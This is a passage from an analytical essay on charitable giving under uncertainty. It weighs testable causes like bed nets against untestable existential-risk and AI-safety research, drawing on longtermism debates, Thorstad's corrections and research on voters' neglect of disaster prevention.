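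Many people do care about what an action actually caused. If two people drive home equally drunk and only one of them hits a child, most of us judge that driver more harshly. But a donor who would be content with lowering the chance of extinction can't observe that chance directly. They need some evidence that it has fallen, so their wish for assurance raises the problem of poor estimates again.

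One proposed repair to difference-making views wouldn't change the choice here. *Better difference-making views* suggests several changes to avoid the problems that Greaves and colleagues found. One is to ignore which state of the world each result belongs to, and compare the worst result of acting with the worst result of doing nothing, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. In the earlier coin-toss example, this comparison favours the option that is better for the world. In the ship case, though, the new ball still improves only one part in 1,000 of the range of results, so the cautious donor still values it at 0.005 lives.

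### A neutral donor who doubts the estimate

The next donor cares only about expected lives saved and doesn't mind if a gift probably achieves nothing. With $1 million, this donor can save 435 lives through bed nets or fund a research programme that its supporters estimate would save 1,000 in expectation. Suppose a typical programme of this kind saves 10 lives per $1 million and, as in the earlier shrinkage example, programmes vary with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

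If the error in the estimate is also one order of magnitude, the expected number of lives after shrinkage is about 380, and the donor should buy nets. If better evidence cuts the error to half an order of magnitude, the expected number rises to about 680, and the donor should fund the research. The decision changes because the estimate is more reliable, while the donor's attitude to risk is the same in both calculations.

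The result also depends on how many lives a typical programme saves. If that number were 50 instead of 10, the average programme would save about 710. Shrinkage could then never lower the supporters' estimate of 1,000 below 710, and the donor should fund the research. Whether unproven programmes are mostly poor is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

The risk-neutral donor can also prefer testable work when the estimates are equally good. In the earlier model, a donor who could drop failed programmes did 2.6 times as much good over ten periods as one who couldn't. Those totals were expected values, so the gain didn't depend on risk aversion. The gain would disappear if the donor could make only one gift and nobody else would learn from it.

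The claim about methods still holds in this case, and so does a limited version of the claim about priorities. The neutral donor has two reasons to favour work with feedback, but a large enough advantage in expected value would outweigh both.

### Whether doubt is itself a risk

Someone who thinks the objection is only risk aversion could answer that doubt about an estimate is just another risk. The programme might save thousands of people or nobody, and a donor who rejects it because of that uncertainty is avoiding a gamble. One commenter in the discussion of Alex came close to this view, suggesting that risk aversion would be especially reasonable if Alex, who was no expert on modelling or AI, worried that the model was wrong.

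The answer is mistaken because a lower expected value is different from a wider spread around the same expected value. Greaves and colleagues define a risk-averse person as someone who prefers the narrower of two gambles with the same average. The neutral donor isn't choosing between equal averages, because doubt lowered the average from 1,000 lives to 380, which is fewer than the nets would save. Anyone who wanted to save the most people on average would make the same choice.

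We can test the answer by keeping the expected number of lives saved fixed. Suppose a donor has allowed for every known doubt and still expects the research to save 500 lives, although the true figure could be almost anything. A risk-neutral donor would fund the research, because 500 is more than the 435 lives expected from buying nets. A risk-averse donor with the same doubts might still buy nets, so doubt and risk aversion are different things.

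Whether Alex's objection is risk aversion depends on what is wrong with the model. If its estimate of 2,500 lives is probably too high, Alex should lower it. If the estimate is as likely to be 1,000 lives too low as 1,000 too high, the average is still 2,500, and only Alex's attitude to risk or ambiguity could justify choosing the poverty charity.

The defender has a good point about some donors. They may shrink an estimate because it is unreliable, find that the cause still looks better than nets, and then refuse to fund it because the estimate is unreliable. These donors have either counted the same doubt twice or added an aversion to uncertainty without noticing.

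Worry about poor knowledge may also produce the risk aversion, rather than the other way round. WIT suggests that some people are averse to risk over difference-making because they know far more about what their own action will do than about how good the whole world will be, so they use caution as a rule of thumb for doing good. WIT questions whether the rule works well, since it can recommend options that are plainly worse for the world. People who follow it only because their knowledge is limited should drop it when they know the odds, as they do with the drum.

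### Two identical gambles

In the next case, two charities each draw one ball from their own drum of 100. If a charity draws the one winning ball, it pays for a treatment that will save 100 people. The other 99 balls do nothing. One charity will publish its result, and the other has promised to keep its result secret forever. A donor can support one of them, once. Everybody knows the odds, so nobody could use the published result to make a better choice later.

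Both gifts save one life in expectation, and both have a 1% chance of making a difference, so no attitude to risk can explain preferring one to the other. Ambiguity aversion can't explain it either, because the odds are known and there is no estimate to improve. Someone who strictly prefers the published result must have some other reason.

A desire for comfort probably doesn't explain the preference for the gift with a published result, since that result has a 99% chance of being bad news. A donor who wanted to feel that the gift had mattered might do better if the result were secret, because they could keep hoping. Both gifts are equally likely to save someone, so a wish to have lived a meaningful life doesn't explain the preference either, unless meaning requires knowing what one achieved.

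The donor might be curious or hope for public credit. They might also suspect that the secretive charity won't really draw a ball, but then they doubt the stated odds, and their worry is again about the estimate. Or they might be acting out of habit. In ordinary life, charities that publish their results are often more trustworthy, and people may keep favouring them even where publishing makes no difference.

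The preference does no harm unless the donor will give up lives for it, rather than just use it to break a tie. Suppose the published draw has a 0.9% chance of success and the secret one has 1%. Choosing the published draw gives up a tenth of the expected benefit for knowledge that helps nobody else. The charge of selfishness is much stronger here than it was against Alex, who at least chose a gift that was sure to save people.

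A defender could therefore revise the reduction to say that critics want assurance for its own sake, whether or not this counts as risk aversion. That would fit someone who pays for the published draw, but still not the neutral donor with the doubtful estimate, who would refuse to pay.

A wish to see results can be useful when people give repeatedly. Suppose a donor would stop giving after five years without visible success but would support a cause with visible results for twenty. The visible cause would then do twice as much good in total even if it did half as much per year. The donor could also satisfy the wish separately. The researcher with the uneasy conscience worked on existential risk but gave money to charities that treat tropical diseases, partly to quiet the doubts. Another commenter recommended an essay by Yudkowsky that advises people to buy the warm feeling of helping separately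 from the most effective help.

### Unknown odds and visible results

The last case has unknown probabilities but good feedback. A clinic has 1,000 patients and a familiar drug that cures half of them. A new drug cures either 20% or 80%, and nobody knows how likely each figure is. Results appear within a week, and the patients can wait that long.

If the clinic had to choose one drug for everyone, a donor with strong ambiguity aversion would choose the familiar one. If the donor gives the worst estimate a weight of 0.8, the new drug is worth 0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 200 = 320 cures, compared with 500 for the familiar drug. Someone who objects only to a lack of feedback should be happy to try the new drug, because the clinic can give it to 100 patients first and then choose the better drug for the other 900.

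This plan cures about 800 people if the new drug is good and about 470 if it is bad. A donor who thinks the two are equally likely expects 635 cures, 135 more than from the familiar drug alone. With feedback, the unknown odds become a reason to experiment. A lack of feedback was not the basis of the objection for a donor who considers only the worst estimate, since that donor would still refuse because 470 is less than the 500 cures from the familiar drug.

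A demand for feedback isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion, because the neutral donor also gains from the trial. A defender could reply that people want feedback because they dislike ambiguity, and this is partly right. The donor who gives the worst estimate a weight of 0.8 would reject the new drug without a trial but accepts the trial plan, valuing it at 536 cures.

Lack of feedback and ambiguity aversion often go together in practice. Greaves and colleagues point out that work against extinction can't draw on "experimentation or feedback" to the extent that well-chosen health programmes can, which makes its effects more ambiguous. Ambiguity aversion is one possible response to the lack of feedback. A donor who is neutral about ambiguity could instead shrink their estimate of the work's effects.

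Visible results also don't remove ambiguity if they arrive too late. In another example from the same paper, Catalina can improve her country after an election if she has a good relationship with the winning party, but she has to build it beforehand. Each party's odds of winning are ambiguous when she chooses, though everyone will later learn who won. She may court both parties if she is averse to ambiguity in the difference she makes, but if she is averse to ambiguity about how well the country does, she has more reason to court the party whose victory she expects to be worse for the country. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* likewise treats risk and ambiguity separately, and argues that avoiding either can be a good reason to divide money between charities.

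### Matching each version to an answer

Aversion to risk or ambiguity explains why donors such as Alex and Evie still refuse after accepting the estimates. It doesn't explain Kaufman's objection, because a donor with neither aversion can share his worry about uncorrected methods. One person can hold several versions of the objection at once, so answering one may not answer the others. Better evidence about a research programme, for example, won't persuade someone who would refuse to replace the red ball.

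| Version of the objection | What it rests on | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "My gift will almost certainly change nothing." | Risk aversion over difference-making | A reason to care about how the world turns out, or to count the gifts of many donors together |
| "The estimate is probably far too high." | A belief that unchecked estimates exaggerate and that most programmes of this kind are poor | More reliable estimates, or evidence that such programmes usually do well |
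| "We can't find our mistakes and improve." | The value of correcting later choices | Precursors, tests or proxies that reveal failures in time, or an advantage in expected value large enough to outweigh the loss |
| "I want to see what my gift did." | A wish to know, for its own sake or for motivation | A smaller gift to a cause with visible results |
| "Nobody knows the odds." | Ambiguity aversion | Evidence that narrows the range of probabilities, or an argument against giving the worst estimate extra weight |

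## How untestability should affect the choice between causes

According to the claim about priorities, people should favour causes whose results they can check. Donors could apply this claim by refusing to fund any untestable work, or just by expecting less from it. Three hypothetical $1 million grants show how much the choice between these policies matters.

- **Nets.** A charity distributes bed nets, which save 435 lives. Trials support the figure.
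- **Detection.** A team tries to recognise new viruses sooner. It can measure its speed every week but can't observe whether it prevented a catastrophe. Supporters estimate that the grant saves 1,000 lives in expectation, with a typical error of half an order of magnitude.
- **Theory.** Researchers study how to control a technology that doesn't exist yet, and nothing they observe can show whether they chose the right problems. Supporters estimate 10,000 lives, with a typical error of two orders of magnitude.

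Suppose, as in the earlier shrinkage example, that a typical prevention programme saves 10 lives per $1 million, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude across programmes. After shrinkage, detection saves about 680 lives in expectation and theory about 330. Theory ranks first if the donor takes the estimates at face value, but last after shrinkage.

### Four policies

A donor who excludes every project whose final outcome can't be observed will buy nets, which would save about 240 fewer expected lives than funding detection. This policy excludes a team that gets weekly feedback along with researchers who get none. If the donor instead accepted partial evidence, such as tests showing that the work is useful against ordinary outbreaks, detection would qualify. But wherever the donor sets the threshold, a project just below it gets nothing, even if billions of lives are at stake.

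A donor who discounts the estimates and then compares them will fund detection. This policy uses all the available evidence, but its answer depends on how many lives a typical programme saves, which nobody has measured. If a typical programme saves 50 lives instead of 10, the discounted estimates are about 1,200 lives for theory and about 930 for detection, so the donor should fund theory.

Kaufman suggested a third policy in 2015 when he wondered whether there was a "sweet spot" between well-understood risks that already had enough money and poorly understood ones where nobody could tell if they were making progress. He thought there might be one because future generations can't vote, so governments may neglect their interests even where progress is possible. A donor who follows this policy funds detection for as long as it is short of money, and doesn't need to know how good a typical programme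 is.

The drawback is that fields can move into the middle range over time, as AI safety partly has since 2015. A donor who waits for a field to become testable relies on someone else to fund the work that makes it so.

The fourth policy is to divide the money between ways of judging. A donor with $3 million could give $1 million each to the options that rank best by trials, by discounted estimates and by estimates taken at face value. All three grants would receive money. The table assumes that each extra $1 million does as much good as the first.

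| Policy | What the donor funds with $3 million | Expected lives if a typical programme saves 10 | Expected lives if a typical programme saves 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude untestable work | Nets | 1,305 | 1,305 |
| Discount, assuming that a typical programme saves 10 | Detection | 2,030 | 2,800 |
| Discount, assuming that a typical programme saves 50 | Theory | 1,000 | 3,610 |
| Prefer the middle range | Detection | 2,030 | 2,800 |
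| Divide between ways of judging | All three | 1,440 | 2,570 |

Dividing the money is never the best or the worst policy in the table. It makes most sense when a foundation's staff can't agree on how to judge causes, or when each cause soon runs out of good projects. But nobody has a principled way to set the shares, so someone who invents a fourth way of judging causes could claim a quarter of the budget for it.

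Discounting is the most defensible of the four because it depends on both the evidence and the stakes. A donor who has considered everything and still thinks 10 and 50 are equally likely should average the two columns, which puts detection slightly ahead of theory. Preferring the middle range is a reasonable shortcut for someone who can't estimate the discount.

### When the stakes overwhelm the discount

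Before shrinkage, theory looked 23 times as good as nets. Shrinkage divided the estimate for theory by about 30, which was just enough to put nets ahead. A finite discount can reverse a comparison only if it is larger than the original advantage.

Suppose the donor also counts everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, and expects 10¹⁴ of them, about 12,500 times the number of people alive today. Nets still save 435 lives in the near term, but detection now saves about 8.5 million in expectation and theory about 4.1 million. The discount no longer affects the choice between theory and nets, but it still puts detection ahead of theory, because a larger future multiplies the value of both. So a donor who cares about the far future still has reason to prefer testable work on extinction to untestable work.

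*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that effects on the far future (from roughly a century from now) matter most in the most important choices people face. This means that in those choices, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefit comes then.

Their argument begins with the number of people who could live later. They then consider the objection that the effects of an action fade with time. They accept that this often happens, but point out that extinction is permanent and that survival could last a very long time. An action that makes extinction slightly less likely can therefore have effects that don't fade. Finally, they compare several ways of reducing risk with bed nets, which they estimate save a life for about $4,000. These are their estimates of the lives each $100 saves,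 for three sizes of future:

| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Of the three kinds of prevention, asteroid defense has the best evidence but the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness. On the smallest estimate of the future's size, only AI safety is more cost-effective than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence for the AI safety figure. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The feedback objection is directed at estimates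 like the second assumption.

With 10¹⁴ future people, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets, so discounting AI safety by a factor of more than 4,000 would reverse the ranking. With 10²⁴ people, the factor would have to exceed 40 trillion. Someone who accepts the largest population figure can therefore agree with nearly everything critics say about unchecked estimates and still prefer AI safety.

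Greaves and MacAskill also offer a fallback: if no known project does more good than bed nets, a society could pay for research to find one, or save its money until a good opportunity appears. They argue that to reject this fallback, critics would have to be nearly certain that nobody will ever find such an opportunity. But the research could lack feedback too, as the projects do.

The forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* argues that disputes about the size of the future are irrelevant, because even a one in 10¹⁶ chance of 10⁵⁶ future people gives 10⁴⁰ people in expectation. The conclusion therefore depends on a probability that no evidence could distinguish from one a million times smaller, and on the assumption that a donation can still affect such a future.

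### Thorstad's corrections

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude, even if future people count as much as present people.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all centuries. Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, because humanity could have 10¹⁶ lives ahead of it. For all those lives to be lived, humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. People today may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the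 risk a million years from now.

Another mistake is to ignore the other risks. Someone saved from an engineered pandemic could still die in a nuclear war, and so could their descendants. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes a simple model from another of Thorstad's papers that shows how much this matters. If every century has the same value and the same risk *r*, then

value of lowering this century's risk = reduction in risk × value of a century ÷ *r*.

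Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth half a century of human life (0.1 ÷ 0.2), and so is halving a risk of 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.02). Removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century, which is a great deal but far less than a future lasting millions of years. Surprisingly, the model also implies that a given reduction, such as one percentage point, is worth less when the risk in later centuries is high.

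Thorstad applied the two corrections to a well-known estimate of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18–50 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to $7,100–20,000, and to $35,000–100,000 if the spending lowered the risk only in the present century. His benchmark for good global health work is about $100 per year of life saved.

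The remaining mistake is to assume that humanity will grow to fill the space available to it. The average woman now has about 2.3 children. Thorstad cites a projection in which that number falls to 1.66 and stays there, so that only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

These corrections can be applied to Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, which imply that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. That saves 100 lives if 10¹⁴ people are still to come. If each century has 10 billion people and a 20% risk, the same reduction saves 0.05 lives. If 30 billion more people are ever born, it saves 0.03 lives, even without any other risks. Spending $100 on nets saves 0.025 lives, so discounting the AI estimate by a factor of just over two would put nets ahead in either case.

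Longtermists can reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon be very low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this is true and that humanity would then last 10,000 centuries. That possibility alone adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with a total of five in the model with a constant 20% risk. The AI figure would rise from 0.05 to about 1 life per $100, which is 40 times the figure for nets.

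Harris reports that Thorstad found three arguments for a time of perils unconvincing: that people will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that settling other planets will protect humanity. Readers objected that he had left to a footnote what they saw as the main argument, that advanced AI could manage the other risks. One asked what danger could plausibly remain at 10% a century forever once a mature civilisation had defences against every known threat. Another replied that expecting AI to remove nearly all risk for the rest of time was wishful thinking. Thorstad has shown that the case for astronomical value depends on risk falling steeply and staying low, but not that this is so improbable that donors can ignore it. Nobody can observe the risk in later centuries to find out.

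### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Governments may therefore not need to settle how many people will live in the future to justify this spending.

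The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has a limit of $9.1 million for preventing one death. The United States has about 330 million people, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all would save 330 lives in expectation. By the agency's standard, a programme that achieved this would be worth about $3 billion, without counting any foreigners or future people.

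If deaths in the catastrophe were spread evenly across the world, about 4% of the people saved would be American. After shrinkage, the constructed detection grant would save one American for about every $36,000, and the theory grant one for every $73,000. Both cost less than a hundredth of the limit, so by this standard the US government should fund both, even if their estimated benefits were discounted by another factor of 100. A donor who could buy nets instead has a much stricter standard, because nets save a life for $2,300.

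Untestability therefore matters less to a government that would otherwise pay millions of dollars to save a life than to a donor who would otherwise buy bed nets. Cost-benefit analysis can justify more government spending on prevention without showing that donors should stop buying nets.

Shulman and Thornley also think democratic governments can't base their policy on the usual longtermist argument, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, lowering the risk by one in 10¹⁵ saves a billion lives in expectation. More moderate longtermist arguments don't justify such sacrifices, but they also don't specify how much risk reduction would justify spending $1 billion. A government can work that out with cost-benefit analysis, and add whatever its citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

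Citizens may be willing to pay something to prevent extinction. Six studies by Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, in the Global Priorities Institute's *Working Papers Series*, surveyed 2,541 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources, but they didn't rank it above every other issue.

### When the work might increase the risk

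All these calculations assume that prevention lowers the risk at least slightly, but some of it might not. A laboratory that collects unknown viruses to give early warning of a pandemic could start one by letting a virus escape.

Suppose, as a constructed example, that such a laboratory changes the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in ten million, but nobody is sure in which direction. That change is worth 800 lives either way, so

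expected lives saved = 800 × (chance that it lowers the risk − chance that it raises the risk).

If the laboratory has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it, it saves 160 lives in expectation. If the chance of lowering the risk is 50%, it saves none, and at 45% it loses 80. Counting 10¹⁴ future people would turn the gain of 160 lives into 2 million and the loss of 80 into 1 million, which makes the decision more important but doesn't help the donor make it.

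Doubt about whether a project helps or harms is more serious than doubt about how much it helps. A donor who knows that a project lowers the risk, but not whether by one in ten million or one in a billion, can be sure it has positive value. If the stakes are large enough, the project is worth funding however small the reduction is. But a donor who can't say whether the project has a 45% or a 60% chance of helping rather than harming doesn't know whether to pay for it or pay to stop it.

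Greaves wrote about this problem in a 2016 paper on cluelessness, which means having no grounds to judge whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad. She thought one form of it was harmless. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent. The driver has no more reason to expect one than the other, so the possibilities cancel out.

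The harder form of cluelessness arises when people have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. The virus laboratory is one case. Bed nets may be another, since the children they save could affect population, economic growth and the environment for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill left these later effects out of their comparison. They thought it unlikely, though possible, that nets are also the best way to improve the far future. Buying nets therefore doesn't avoid cluelessness for a donor who counts all long-run effects, though it does for one who cares mostly about people alive today, because trials have shown that nets help them.

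Many longtermists hoped that work on existential risk would escape the problem, since people can identify a threat and act against it. Thorstad doubts this, arguing that if leading estimates overlooked three important factors, they have probably overlooked others. This is good evidence that the estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. It is weaker evidence against the view that prevention does more good than harm, because his three corrections make prevention less valuable without making it harmful. There would be stronger reason to doubt that view if the work could backfire in a specific way, such as through a leak, or if there were a serious chance that the future will be miserable, as in Pettigrew's model.

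Discounting handles the chance of harm badly unless the donor estimates that chance separately, because shrinkage on an order-of-magnitude scale, as in the three grants, can make a value small but never negative. Partial tests are especially useful for this estimate. Inspectors can count how often ordinary pathogens escape from laboratories, for example, long before anyone could observe a change in the risk of extinction.

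### Prevention that voters don't notice

Untestability can also make a cause more attractive if it keeps other funders away. Nobody gets credit for prevention when nobody can see what it achieved, so good opportunities may go unfunded.

Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using floods, storms and other natural disasters in the United States. They combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in more than 3,000 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national changes in each election, to separate the effects of spending from permanent differences between counties.

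Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different election each time. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative in four of these analyses, close to zero in the other, and never statistically significant.

From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about a sixteenth as much. Preparedness spending fell relative to relief, from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election. Without fire department grants, which were mostly related to terrorism, the 2004 figure was 1 cent.

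Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The figure is uncertain. In the analysis that allowed for earlier damage and relief, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on damage ran from about a quarter of the main estimate to nearly twice that estimate. Even a quarter of $15 would be a good return. If the same relationship held at higher spending, the government would have to spend roughly 12 times as much before another dollar prevented only a dollar of damage.

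They suggested several reasons why voters didn't reward such a good investment. Relief often goes directly to individuals, while a flood defence protects a whole area. Journalists cover rescues more than preparations. The benefits may arrive after the politician has left office, and some voters may care less about the future. Voters also can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations, which is the feedback objection's claim about outcomes applied to an ordinary flood.

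Later research suggests that voters do value prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% would prioritize relief. More people still favored prevention after reading arguments for both sides, and even groups that distrusted government preferred it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

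The findings are compatible. Gilens and colleagues told people what prevention was before asking about it, and described to some of them an imaginary governor who had spent more on it. Real voters may never hear that their government has spent more on prevention, so they may want it but fail to reward it, as Gilens and colleagues suggest. Politicians may also misread voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Under either explanation, good prevention goes underfunded because its results are hard to see.

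Neglect can outweigh the discount for untestability if the discount is small enough. Suppose two causes would do equally well with equal budgets, and each doubling of a cause's budget adds the same benefit. If one cause has a sixteenth of the other's money, as preparedness does compared with relief in Healy and Malhotra's data, the next dollar achieves 16 times as much there. That would easily outweigh a discount by a factor of 1.5, as shrinkage produced for the detection grant, but not the factor of 30 it produced for theory.

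Donors can easily count neglect twice. If supporters have already allowed for a cause's small budget when they estimate what the next $1 million would achieve, the donor shouldn't also multiply that estimate by 16 for neglect. Greaves and MacAskill's figures likewise depend on current spending being small, and they weren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

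A small budget can also mean that other funders looked at the projects and judged them poor. Healy and Malhotra could rule this out for preparedness because they measured the damage it prevented, but nobody can measure that for work against extinction. Neglect is better evidence of an opportunity when funders stayed away for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as an election before the benefits arrive. The field must also be able to use the money. If its projects are short of people rather than funds, as Kaufman thought in 2022, another $1 million will achieve little even if the budget is small.
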